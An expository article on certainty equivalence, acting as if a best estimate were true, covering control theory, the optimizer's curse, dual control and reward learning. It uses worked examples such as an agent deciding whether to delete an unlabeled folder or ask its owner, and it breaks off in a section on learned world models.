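# Acting on a best guess: certainty equivalence in control, planning, reward learning and AI agents

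## What it means to act on a best guess, and when it is harmless

Certainty equivalence means choosing an action as if the best estimate of an unknown quantity were its true value. The name comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with controlling systems that respond to commands over time, such as aircraft, furnaces and power grids. A certainty-equivalent controller estimates whatever it cannot observe directly, then ignores the uncertainty in that estimate when choosing what to do. DTU Compute's *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a set of university lecture slides, gives the recipe as "Use the parameter estimate as the true parameters". The slides compare this with a "cautious" controller, which also accounts for how uncertain the estimate is.

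Many AI systems estimate something and then act as if the estimate were correct. One program learns to score what people like, then searches for whatever scores highest. Another learns a model of how a street or a game behaves and uses it to plan its moves. This approach takes less work because designers can build the estimator and the optimizer separately, and the optimizer has only one problem to solve. Sometimes ignoring the uncertainty makes the decisions no worse. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence* recounts that Simon and Theil proved this in the 1950s for linear systems with quadratic costs. In other problems it does great damage, and fairly simple mathematics can distinguish the harmless cases from the harmful ones.

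Economists use the similar term "certainty equivalent" for something different. HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines the certainty equivalent of a gamble as the sure income that gives a person the same utility as the gamble. If someone's utility is the square root of their money, a coin toss for 100 or nothing has an expected utility of 5. A sure 25 would give the same utility, so the certainty equivalent is 25. The average prize is 50, and the difference of 25 is the risk premium. This calculation uses the whole spread of outcomes, which a certainty-equivalent controller ignores.

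An AI system may have to guess at the reward (what people want, written as a score for outcomes), at the world (what follows from each action) and at the human (how a person's choices or feedback depend on what the person wants). The guess about the human is easy to overlook because it is usually part of the guess about the reward. Software that infers people's goals from their behaviour needs a model of how goals lead to behaviour. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, note that such methods must either assume this model or learn it from data, and that a wrong assumption almost always yields wrong rewards.

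### One folder, three ways to choose

Suppose a software agent is clearing disk space and finds an unlabeled folder. Given the evidence, the folder is scratch space with probability 0.9, and deleting it gains 1. With probability 0.1 it holds the only copy of someone's data, and deleting it loses 100. Leaving it alone gains and loses nothing. The agent can also ask the owner, which loses 0.1 in time and annoyance. The two probabilities form the agent's posterior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to the possible values of an unknown after seeing the evidence.

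θ denotes the unknown, here the kind of folder, and U(a, θ) is the payoff of action a. The *certainty-equivalent action* maximizes U(a, θ̂), where θ̂ is a single best guess of θ. If the agent guesses the most likely case, that the folder is scratch, the certainty-equivalent action is to delete it. The expected payoff of deleting is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 100 = −9.1.

The *marginalized action* maximizes the average of U(a, θ) over the posterior. Deleting now scores −9.1 and leaving the folder alone scores 0, so the agent leaves it alone.

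Neither calculation includes the option of asking the owner. To include it, the agent has to work out what it would do after each possible answer, average the resulting gains over the answers, and subtract 0.1 for asking. If the owner says "scratch", the agent deletes and gains 1; if the owner says "only copy", it does nothing and gains 0. The expected value of asking is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 − 0.1 = 0.8.

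| Action | If scratch (0.9) | If only copy (0.1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | −100 | −9.1 |
| Leave alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

Asking the question is valuable only because the answer changes what the agent does next. The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before acting, less the cost of learning it. Here it is 0.8, since the best the agent can do without asking is 0. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists several older measures, including Howard's "buying price" from 1967, the most one should pay to find out. By that measure, the owner's answer is worth up to 0.9.

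An agent that acts on the likeliest case gets a different figure because it treats the folder as certainly scratch. No answer could then change its plan, so asking only loses 0.1. The agent therefore never asks, however small that loss becomes. Whenever a system replaces a quantity with a best guess, it calculates that learning more about that quantity has no value.

If p is the chance that the folder holds an only copy, deleting it averages 1 − 101p. That is better than leaving the folder alone, which scores zero, when p is below one in 101. Asking averages 0.9 − p, which is better than deleting when p is above one in a thousand and better than leaving the folder alone when p is below nine in ten. Asking is therefore the best of the three between those two values, and it is reasonable to delete without asking only when p is below one in a thousand.

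The value of 0.8 for asking assumes that the owner always answers correctly. Suppose the owner mistakenly calls the folder scratch in 5 per cent of the cases where it is an only copy. The agent then destroys data with probability 0.005, and asking is worth 0.3. If the error rate in those cases is 8 per cent, asking is worth nothing.

Looking ahead takes more work than either of the simpler rules because the order of averaging and choosing matters. Averaging first and then choosing gives 0 for the folder, while choosing after each answer and then averaging gives 0.9, before the deduction for asking the question. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a 2007 paper that its author wrote with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu on this difficulty. Nested maxima reduce to a single maximum and nested averages to a single average, but a problem that mixes the two does not simplify,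 so someone has to work through it branch by branch.

### Why the average reward is often enough

The agent that deleted the folder made a mistake by acting on the most likely reward. If it had instead used the average reward and acted as if deletion were certainly worth −9.1, it would have left the folder alone, which is also the marginalized action. Deletion isn't worth −9.1 for any folder the agent could meet, but using that value still leads to the right choice between deleting and doing nothing.

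This holds well beyond folders. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in every situation. If the agent knows how the world responds to its actions, the policy determines how often, on average, the agent will visit each state. A policy that visits state A twice and state B five times on average is worth 2R(A) + 5R(B), whatever the rewards R(A) and R(B) turn out to be. Its average worth over all the rewards the agent considers possible is therefore twice the mean of R(A) plus five times the mean of R(B). The spread of the rewards and any correlation between them don't affect this average.

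Ramachandran and Amir proved the general version in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), which studies software that watches an expert and infers a posterior over the rewards the expert might be pursuing. For a fixed policy, the vector of values is V = (I − γT)⁻¹R, where R is the vector of rewards, T is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another under that policy, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Each row of the inverse matrix is a list of weights w, the expected discounted visits to each state from one starting state, so the value from that starting state is w · R. Because the weights do not depend on the rewards, the average of w · R over the posterior is w · (average R). The policy that is best for the average reward therefore also has the highest average value.

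Ramachandran and Amir state the theorem for every norm of the loss across starting states, but their proof establishes it only for average value, because a norm that weights large losses more heavily is no longer linear. For average value, an agent loses nothing by combining everything it has inferred about what people want into one reward function and optimizing that, provided that the reward function is the mean, the payoff is linear in the unknown, and the agent will learn nothing more that could change its actions.

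### Where it breaks

Systems often use a guess other than the mean. In the folder example, "scratch" is the most likely case, but deleting the folder on that guess loses 9.1 on average. Ramachandran and Amir warn that posteriors over rewards typically have several peaks, because many different goals explain the same behaviour, and that the mean represents such a posterior better than the highest peak does. They also show that, when the expert is perfect and fully observed, an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell is equivalent to picking the most probable reward under one particular prior. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, policies from their method lost substantially less value than policies from the earlier one. The two methods also differ in their priors and in how they treat an expert's mistakes, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain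 came from using the mean.

Payoffs can also be non-linear in the unknown. A traveller who allows exactly the average journey time to the airport misses about half of all flights. Payoffs tend to be non-linear in the transition probabilities, even when they are linear in the reward, because the visit weights depend on those probabilities through a matrix inverse. Suppose a plan has ten steps that must all succeed, and every step has the same unknown reliability, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0.8. Using the mean reliability of 0.9 gives the plan a 35 per cent chance of success, but averaging over the two cases gives 55 per cent. An agent that plans with the mean would therefore reject this plan for one with a known 45 per cent chance.

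In such cases even the instruction "put in the mean" is ambiguous, as van de Water and Willems (1981) pointed out in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*. Suppose a system's state equals a, an unknown that is 0 or 4 with even odds, so its mean is 2. The same system can be described by b, the square root of a, which is 0 or 2 and has a mean of 1. Squaring that mean gives a state of 1 instead of 2, so the best guess depends on how the system is written down. Van de Water and Willems avoid the problem by averaging actions. They find the best action for each possible value of the unknown, then take the mean of those actions given the observations. This suits a rudder or a valve, which can sit at an intermediate position, but not the decision to delete the folder, because a partial deletion is not useful.

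Optimizing the average reward also fails when the agent can learn more before acting. If the only-copy case is rarer, say one in two hundred, deleting the folder now averages +0.495, so an agent that optimizes the average reward deletes it. But if the owner is going to label the folder tomorrow, waiting until then is worth 0.995, about twice as much. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) treats the general case, in which an agent has a fixed probability at each step of learning the true reward. The best policy before that moment balances the average reward against a measure of how well the agent could do afterwards across the rewards it might turn out to have, with the balance set by the probability of learning. In effect, the agent should give up some average reward to keep its options open, but a single averaged reward function, defined over outcomes alone, gives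 it no reason to do so. Control theorists have a related idea called the dual effect, in which an action can influence both the state of the system and the information that will be available later.

When a decision comes with a limit on the chance of disaster, the average payoff is the wrong summary. Deleting the folder, with its one-in-two-hundred chance of irreversible loss, has the same average payoff as a harmless chore worth 0.495, but a rule that allows at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of such loss forbids the deletion and permits the chore. If the right penalty for lost data is known, raising it from 100 to that value can replace the limit. A limit is most useful when nobody can set the penalty with confidence, or when the data belong to someone who never agreed to the risk.

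The last failure comes from searching over many options. An agent that takes the option with the highest estimate will tend to pick one it has overestimated. For example, if ten restaurants are equally good, the one with the best reviews probably got them by luck.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their basic case, several options have exactly equal worth. The decision-maker's estimate of each is right on average but has a random error, drawn from a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and independent of the other errors. The highest estimate is then the one with the most positive error. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their figures. On average, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. This average error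 keeps growing as options are added, but more and more slowly, and is a little under five standard deviations with a million options.

Even when the options differ in true value, the amount by which the agent overrates its pick averages zero or more. The pick's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so the agent overrates its pick by at least as much as it overrates the best option. The overrating of the best option averages zero because each estimate, taken alone, is right on average.

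When the options differ in value, the best one wins more often and the expected disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their figures for three evenly spaced options. When the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22 in the original, even though the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two standard deviations, it is 0.21, up from 0.05. The bias also shrinks when the estimates share errors. If two equally good options are each equally likely to be overrated or underrated by the same amount, and the errors are independent, at least one option is overrated three times out of four. If the errors always match, the winner is overrated half the time and underrated half the time, so the bias vanishes.

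Overestimating the chosen option cannot lead to a worse choice in the basic case, where all the options are equally good. *The optimizer's curse* identifies the problem as the inflated estimate of what the choice will bring, which does not necessarily mean that the choice was bad. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies randomized experiments, also distinguishes overestimating the winner from regret at having picked the wrong option, and finds that the best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about.

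An inflated estimate can lead to a bad choice when there is a reliable alternative, which is often to do nothing. Suppose deleting any one of ten folders would do slight harm, with a value of −0.5, and the agent's estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the agent considers one folder, it wrongly judges deletion worthwhile about 31 per cent of the time. If it considers all ten and picks the one with the highest estimate, that deletion appears worthwhile more than 97 per cent of the time, so the wider search makes the agent nearly certain to do harm.

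Unequal errors mislead people who pick the highest estimate in a similar way. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a discussion forum post, described ten boxes of gold coins with estimated contents written on the lids. One box is marked 50, with almost no error. The other nine estimates have large errors, and the highest is 60. The commenter had generated all nine from a true count of 45 coins, so choosing the box marked 60 yields about five fewer coins than choosing the box marked 50.

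Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate of an option's value with a prior (the probabilities held before seeing the estimates) and rank the options by their posterior means. Suppose true values vary from option to option with a standard deviation of 1, and so do the errors in the estimates. Each posterior mean is then halfway between the overall average and the estimate. With ten options, the highest estimate is on average 2.18 above the overall average. The agent expects that option's value to be 1.09 above the overall average, which matches what it gets on average.

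Ranking options by posterior mean avoids the curse because a posterior mean is right on average given the data, and the agent chooses the winner using only those data. Learning which option won therefore adds no information, and the winner's posterior mean needs no further correction. The original estimates are instead right on average given the true values, which the agent does not know when it chooses. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) illustrates why posterior means need no correction with an example from Senn about drug compounds. True effects have variance 1 and measurements have error variance 4, so the posterior mean is a fifth of the measured effect. A compound with a measured effect of 5 has a posterior mean of 1, whether someone picked it in advance or because it came top of a long list.

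All of this depends on the prior being right. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) proves that selection leaves the posterior unchanged when true values and data come jointly from the assumed distributions, and stresses that analysts must check the prior's calibration. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities come from, and explores a rule that doesn't need them, in which the decision-maker sets a minimum acceptable result and chooses the option that would still meet it under the largest errors. With a minimum of 40 coins and error scales of 20 and 1, the box marked 60 still meets the minimum if its error is no more than its error scale, while the box marked 50 does so with an error up to ten times its scale. Pessimism, which some designers use in training language models, also lowers the value of options about which little is known. Both rules lower the average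 payoff somewhat if the prior was good.

In the folder example, averaging over the possibilities doesn't protect an agent whose probabilities are wrong. An agent that puts the chance of an only copy at one in two thousand will delete without asking, because it correctly calculates an expected value of 0.95 for deleting and 0.90 for asking. If the real rate among such folders is one in ten, it loses an average of 9.1 per deletion, the same as an agent that never averaged at all.

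## Control of a linear system with estimated parameters

Acting on a best guess is optimal in the linear systems with quadratic costs that Herbert Simon (1956) and Henri Theil (1957) studied. In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the control input, plus random noise. A quadratic cost grows with the square of each deviation from the target and the square of each input. In Theil's 1957 note, the result applies to the first action of a plan. Under certain conditions, the first action that maximizes expected utility is the one a planner would choose after setting every uncertain quantity to its mean.

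Hansen and Sargent, in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, describe the resulting method as two steps. The decision-maker first optimizes as if the future were fully known, then replaces the unknown values with the best forecasts. They find a similar split when the decision-maker wants a rule that tolerates errors in the model, with only the forecasting step changed.

### Why only the mean matters

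Suppose a room is equally likely to be at its target temperature or 4 degrees above it. A controller can change the temperature by u degrees, and the loss is the square of the remaining deviation plus the square of u. The mean deviation is 2, so a best-guess controller minimizes (2 + u)² + u², which means cooling the room by 1 degree. The loss calculated from the mean deviation is then 2, but the true average loss is 6, because the loss is 2 if the room was on target and 10 if it was too warm.

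The controller has underestimated its cost by 4, the variance of the unknown temperature. It would have underestimated the cost of every other option by the same amount, including doing nothing or cooling by 2 degrees, so the error doesn't change which option has the lowest cost.

In the general one-dimensional system, the next state is ax + bu + w, where x is the present state, u is the input and w is zero-mean noise. The mean square of the next state is (ax̂ + bu)² + a²P + W, where x̂ is the mean of x, P is its variance and W is the variance of the noise. Only the first term contains u, so the best input depends on x̂ alone. For a plan with many steps, the same argument applies at each step, working backwards from the last, because the lowest achievable cost from each step onwards is again a quadratic plus a constant.

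Limits on the state or the input can make certainty equivalence suboptimal. If a heater has a maximum output, the cost of the remaining steps is one quadratic function of the state where the limit binds and another where it doesn't. When noise can carry the state from one region to the other, the best input depends on the spread of the noise. *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli, 2014) gives an algorithm that finds starting states from which certainty equivalence is still exactly optimal. In the paper's model of a building with heated and cooled floor slabs, those states cover the whole operating range.

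### Joining a filter to a regulator

A controller usually has to estimate the state from noisy sensors. The standard method for linear systems is the Kalman filter. At each step, it predicts the next state from the last estimate and the input, then moves the prediction part of the way towards the new sensor reading. If the prediction is 2 with a variance of 4, and the sensor reads 3 with a noise variance of 1, the filter moves 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, of the way. The new estimate is 2.8, with a variance of 0.8.

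The other component is the linear-quadratic regulator, which multiplies the state by a fixed gain to get the input. Engineers calculate this gain from the dynamics and the cost weights, as if the controller had exact measurements of the state. They calculate the filter's correction from the dynamics and the noise variances. They then give the regulator the filter's estimate in place of the true state. The combination is optimal when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic and the noise is Gaussian.

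This is the best-known case of the separation principle. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) defines separation as the case in which some optimal controller uses the data only through the estimated mean of the state. Certainty equivalence also requires the controller to apply the same formula to that estimate as it would to the true state.

The controller and filter designs don't interfere because the input has no effect on the estimation error. The true state moves to ax + bu + w and the filter predicts ax̂ + bu. The difference is a(x − x̂) + w, which doesn't depend on u. Experimenting with the input therefore can't improve the next estimate.

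### Doyle's counterexample

The cancellation requires the filter to have the right value of b. Suppose the actuator delivers m times the commanded input, but the filter's model has m = 1. The estimation error then gains an extra term, (m − 1)bu, so every input disturbs the estimate.

In 1978 John Doyle showed how much damage this can do. A linear-quadratic regulator that sees the whole state stays stable even if the actuator is nearly twice as strong or half as strong as its model says. Control theorists had wondered whether any such guarantee survives when the regulator relies on a filter. Doyle proved that none does, using a system with two states:

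- x₁ changes at the rate x₁ + x₂ + w.
- x₂ changes at the rate x₂ + u + w.
- The sensor reads x₁ plus noise of intensity 1.

Without control, both states grow exponentially. The noise w has intensity σ, and the cost is q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal regulator sets u to −f times the sum of the two estimated states, where f = 2 + √(4 + q). The optimal filter corrects each estimate by d times the difference between the sensor reading and its predicted value, where d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

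With the regulator and filter connected, the system can be stable only if two expressions are both positive:

- 1 + (1 − m)df
- d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df

The first is positive only if m is below 1 + 1/(df), and the second only if m is above 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df). If q and σ are both 60, then d and f are both 10, and the system becomes unstable when the actuator is 1 per cent too strong or 8 per cent too weak. If d and f are both 100, it becomes unstable when the actuator is only 0.01 per cent too strong or about 1 per cent too weak. Raising q and σ further can make these margins arbitrarily small. Doyle remarked that engineers often made such changes because they believed the changes improved a design's sensitivity.

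The controller in this example is optimal on average over the noise in its model. But the model treats the actuator's strength as known exactly, so the design doesn't protect against errors in it. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design separately, and suggested designing the filter as if the system had additional noise.

### When the controller estimates the dynamics

Simon and Theil's argument no longer applies when a and b have to be estimated. If the estimation errors are independent, the average of (ax + bu)² is (âx + b̂u)² + var(a)x² + var(b)u², where â and b̂ are the estimates. A certainty-equivalent controller leaves out the var(b)u² term, even though it depends on the input u.

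The omission matters little when the estimates are good. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) studied controllers designed once from estimated dynamics and then run indefinitely. Let ε be a bound on the error in the estimated matrices A and B, the many-dimensional versions of a and b. They proved that the certainty-equivalent controller's cost per step exceeds the ideal controller's by at most C₂ε², where C₂ depends on the system. Dean and colleagues had proved a bound of the form C₁ε for an earlier robust controller, which allows for errors in the model.

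The square appears because a smooth cost curve is flat at its lowest point. A small error in the estimated dynamics produces a roughly proportional error in the gain, which raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of the gain error. Estimation errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of samples, so a hundred times as much data makes ε ten times smaller. The bound on excess cost then falls a hundredfold for the certainty-equivalent controller but only tenfold for Dean and colleagues' controller.

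Both guarantees require ε to be small, but Mania and colleagues stress that it must be much smaller to guarantee that the certainty-equivalent controller keeps the system stable. The constant in their bound is also much larger, growing with the fifteenth power of a number that reflects the size of the system's matrices, while the comparable part of the robust bound grows with the square. When both bounds hold, the certainty-equivalent one is lower only if ε is below C₁/C₂. At moderate error the robust controller is safer, and Dean and colleagues' experiments showed the same pattern.

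Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, give a one-dimensional example of a moderate estimation error. The true system has a = 1.05 and b = 1, so a deviation grows by 5 per cent per step without control. The cost function gives inputs a weight of 1,000 and the state a weight of 1. If a is estimated as 1.01, about 4 per cent too low, the certainty-equivalent gain is −0.0424. This gain is optimal for the estimated system, where it shrinks a deviation by about 3 per cent per step. In the true system, the deviation still grows by about 0.8 per cent per step and doubles in roughly 90 steps, so the long-run cost is infinite.

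A controller designed for the worst case avoids this. Fujinami and colleagues point out that the gain calculated for the largest plausible value of *a* stabilizes every plausible system, as long as the plausible values all lie between 0.3 and 1.8.

Averaging the cost over plausible systems, which roboticists call domain randomization, also rules out the bad gain, because a gain has infinite average cost if the systems it fails to stabilize have any positive probability together. But a normal posterior gives some probability to every range of values of a, so every fixed gain has infinite average cost and averaging can't rank them. Fujinami and colleagues instead average over a bounded region around the estimate and shrink the region as data accumulate.

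They proved that averaging over this region matches the certainty-equivalent controller's rate of improvement when data are plentiful. They also proved that robust control can improve at the faster rate, with excess cost falling in inverse proportion to the number of experiments. The earlier contrast between linear and squared error therefore came partly from the choice of controller and proof. The robust bound still has worse constants.

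In Fujinami and colleagues' simulations of a three-state system, with 500 random seeds, the averaging and robust controllers both stabilized the system with fewer experiments than the certainty-equivalent one. With more data, averaging matched certainty equivalence, while the robust controller performed worse. Averaging also outperformed certainty equivalence on a simulated pendulum when data were scarce. Nobody has yet proved this advantage with scarce data, and their theorem requires more experiments for averaging than for certainty equivalence.

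### Hitting a target with an unknown gain

A simpler problem shows how caution affects a single decision. A controller chooses an input u to make the output bu equal a target r. It doesn't know b, but its posterior for b has mean m and variance s². The expected squared error is (r − mu)² + s²u².

A certainty-equivalent controller ignores the second term and chooses r/m, which gives an expected cost of s²r²/m². Minimizing the whole expression gives the cautious input, mr/(m² + s²), with an expected cost of s²r²/(m² + s²). DTU Compute's slides derive the cautious law for a wider class of systems and note that it becomes the certainty-equivalent law as the variance goes to zero.

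With r = 1, m = 0.1 and s = 0.5, the certainty-equivalent input is 10 and its expected cost is 25. The cautious input is about 0.38, with an expected cost of about 0.96. Doing nothing has a cost of 1, so acting on the best guess is 25 times worse. The certainty-equivalent input is worse than doing nothing whenever s is larger than |m|. In this example, the sign of b is uncertain, so a large input has a good chance of pushing the output far in the wrong direction.

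The cautious controller avoids the disaster, but its average output is only about 0.04, when the target is 1. It also learns very little about b. If the measurement noise has variance 1, an input of u reduces the variance of b from s² to s²/(1 + s²u²). The cautious input reduces it from 0.25 to 0.24, while the certainty-equivalent input reduces it to less than 0.01.

The table shows the controller over two rounds, assuming that b has a normal distribution and stays constant, and that the controller is cautious in the second round. The costs leave out sensor noise.

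| First input | Expected cost, round 1 | Standard deviation of b afterwards | Expected cost, round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| 0.38 (cautious) | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 1.89 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1.87 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 2.28 |
| 10 (best guess) | 25.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 25.21 |

The best first input is about 0.75, nearly twice the cautious one. It does almost no better than no input in the first round, and its advantage comes from improving the second. If more rounds followed, a larger first input would be worthwhile because the controller would use what it learned more often.

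A cautious controller can fail completely when b changes over time. Suppose drift in b adds 0.05 to its variance each round. The cautious input removes only 0.01, so the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.29. If the estimate stays at 0.1, the next cautious input falls to 0.33, which provides even less information about b. DTU Compute's slides call this the turn-off phenomenon, in which uncertainty shrinks the input and so lets the uncertainty grow. The slides describe the cautious controller as suitable for systems with almost constant parameters, but not for time-varying systems in general. Their suggested fixes include setting a minimum input size, capping the variance used in the formula and adding a test signal.

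### Dual control

*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) credits A. A. Feldbaum with introducing the term "dual control" in 1960 for the trade-off between steering a system and learning about it. An optimal dual controller treats its uncertainty as part of the state. In the unknown-gain problem, it tracks m and s², calculates how each input would change them, and weighs the immediate cost against the value of better decisions later. With one round left, there are no later decisions to improve, so it chooses the same input as the cautious controller. Exact solutions can be computed only for very small problems.

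Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, solved one such problem numerically after replacing the normal random term with one that takes only two values. The best input for the current round alone equals the current estimate of the unknown parameter, so when the estimate is small, this input is small and reveals little about the parameter. They found that the optimal input is noticeably larger than the single-round input when the estimate is small and its variance is large, and that the two are almost equal otherwise. Probing is therefore worthwhile mainly when the parameter is very uncertain and ordinary inputs would reveal little about it.

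*First Order Dual Control* (Norman, 1976) compared the approaches in ten-period simulations, averaging costs over 100 runs. The controller started with only five observations and had to bring a system to a target in the last period. It had little reason to act earlier except to learn.

| Final target | Parameters known | Certainty-equivalent | Cautious | Approximate dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25 | 17.36 | 9.67 | 10.49 |
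| 10 | 5.65 | 31.98 | 46.53 | 18.72 |
| 100 | 54 | 1,726 | 3,512 | 163 |
| 1,000 | 4,947 | 161,511 | 83,697 | 5,963 |

The dual controller's advantage is very large when the final target is far away, because a small error in the estimated parameters produces a large miss. The cautious controller does worse than the certainty-equivalent one at targets of 10 and 100. Norman attributes this to how much each had learned. The certainty-equivalent controller's bolder inputs incidentally produced more information about the parameters. With a target of 100, it had both stronger evidence about them before the final decision and the lower cost in 70 of the 100 runs.

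A controller can also probe too much. In a second experiment, deviations carried over fully from one period to the next, so early mistakes were hard to undo. Over three sets of 100 runs, the dual controller's average cost was 20.5 and the cautious controller's was 15.9. Norman describes a run in which the first estimate of the input's effect was 0.157, when the true value was 1. The dual controller probed with an input of about −8, having calculated the probe's cost from the same poor estimate that made probing attractive. The system moved about six times as far as the estimate implied, and the dual controller's total cost was 47.7, compared with 12.4 for the cautious controller.

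Rantzer's controller is designed for the worst case rather than the average. It assumes that A is known and that B lies in a bounded set, which may leave the sign of the input's effect unknown. If the sign is unknown, no fixed linear controller can be guaranteed to stabilize an unstable system. In one dimension, if deviations grow by 10 per cent per step, a fixed gain k would have to make both 1.1 − k and 1.1 + k smaller than 1 in size, which is impossible. Rantzer derives an explicit rule that guarantees a limit on total cost relative to the size of the disturbances. When the data are sufficient, the rule is ordinary certainty equivalence, and when they aren't, it adds a random component to the input. In a two-state simulation, the controller stayed inactive for three steps, randomized its input for one step and quickly learned the unknown parameters. The result covers systems with a single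 input.

### When there is no reason to probe

In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published a theorem about when a controller can ignore the dual effect. They showed that, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and any kind of sensor, certainty equivalence is optimal for every choice of cost weights if and only if past inputs never affect the variance of the state estimate. A system with a Kalman filter meets this condition because the input cancels out of the estimation error.

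Derpich and Yüksel found an error in half of the proof. Bar-Shalom and Tse had observed that the certainty-equivalent input changes with the weight the cost function gives to control effort, while the term for future uncertainty doesn't depend on that weight. They concluded that one input could not minimize both parts of the cost for every weight unless the input had no effect on the uncertainty. They overlooked the case where the estimated state is zero. The certainty-equivalent input is then zero for every weight, and zero might also be the input that leaves the least uncertainty.

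In Derpich and Yüksel's counterexample, the input affects what the controller learns, but certainty equivalence is still optimal. The state starts with a mean of zero, and the first sensor reading carries no information. The second reading shows only whether the state is positive or negative. It is most informative when both signs are equally likely, which happens if the first input is zero. Any other first input pushes the state to one side and makes the reading more predictable.

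The half of the theorem that justifies the shortcut still holds, so certainty equivalence is optimal if inputs don't affect the uncertainty. Derpich and Yüksel prove that a weaker condition is enough. But it no longer follows that if a controller's inputs affect what it learns, acting on its best guess must make it perform worse.

### Settling on the wrong parameters

*Adaptive control of Markov chains, I* (Borkar and Varaiya, 1979) showed that a certainty-equivalent controller can keep updating its estimate and still settle on a wrong parameter value. The paper studied systems that move randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on an unknown parameter from a finite set. At each step the controller finds the parameter value that best fits the data and applies the control law designed for that value. The estimate converges, but its limit only has to predict correctly how the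 system behaves under the control law the controller is then using.

Suppose a machine has two settings. The first succeeds half the time, and the controller estimates this correctly. The second succeeds 80 per cent of the time, but after a few unlucky trials the controller estimates 30 per cent. From then on it uses only the first setting, where every result agrees with its model, so it never corrects the estimate for the second. It would correct an overestimate, because it would keep using the second setting and the failures would lower the estimate.

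The surviving errors therefore tend to underestimate the best achievable reward. The controller's current policy is optimal under its model, so when the model correctly predicts that policy's results, the best reward possible under the model is the one the controller already gets. The true best can't be lower than that. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as a bias towards models with lower optimal rewards, and studies a remedy that deliberately favours models with higher ones. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) identifies the same problem in current reinforcement learning with learned models. Unlike the optimizer's curse, which makes an agent overrate the option it picks, this problem leaves the agent underrating options it has stopped trying.

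Linear systems with quadratic costs have the same weakness, as *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems* (2022) explains. If the input is always K times the state, the data determine only the sum a + bK. For example, if state and input have equal cost weights and the controller estimates that a = 1 and b = 1, its optimal gain is −0.618, which leaves 0.382 of each deviation after one step. If the true values are a = 1.618 and b = 2, the system behaves identically under that gain, so more data cannot reveal the mistake. The loss in this case is small, about 3 per cent of the optimal cost.

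Adding random noise to the inputs gives the controller the data it needs to correct its estimates. Researchers measure the controller's performance by its regret, the total extra cost over T steps compared with a controller that knew the system from the start. Mania and colleagues showed that certainty equivalence with gradually shrinking input noise has regret that grows roughly as √T. Simchowitz and Foster proved in 2020 that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case, except by logarithmic factors.

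Some systems don't need the continuing noise. Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, show that this depends on whether the errors hidden by the optimal controller would change the controller. If the objective doesn't penalize inputs, the optimal gain in one dimension is −a/b. Small errors that stay hidden under that gain multiply a and b by the same factor, so they leave the gain unchanged. If the objective penalizes inputs and both parameters are unknown, hidden errors do change the gain.

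Vignola and colleagues prove that when the hidden errors are harmless, certainty equivalence has expected regret of order log² T after a short period of exploration. Ignoring constants, that is about 190 for a million steps, compared with 1,000 for √T. They also construct a family of systems, including one with harmful hidden errors, for which every method's worst-case regret is at least of order √T.

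The algorithm supplements its best guess with a controller already known to stabilize the true system. It starts with this controller, uses it while exploring, and returns to it permanently if the estimated model has no valid solution, the calculated gain is too large, or the state exceeds a set limit. Without these checks, a rare bad estimate could destabilize the system and cause harm that outweighs everything gained by learning quickly.

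## Planning with a learned model of the world

Most systems are not linear, and often nobody has equations for them. An agent can instead learn from experience what its actions lead to. In this approach, called model-based reinforcement learning, the agent repeats three steps. First, it fits a model, often called a world model, to its records of past states, actions and outcomes. It then simulates many plans in the model and picks the one that scores best. Finally, it carries out that plan, or only the first action before planning again, and adds the results to its records. A certainty-equivalent agent fits a single model and plans as if that model were the real world.

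### Plans that work only in the model

A fitted model is usually most accurate in situations that resemble its data. Its predictions for unfamiliar situations may be much too high or too low.

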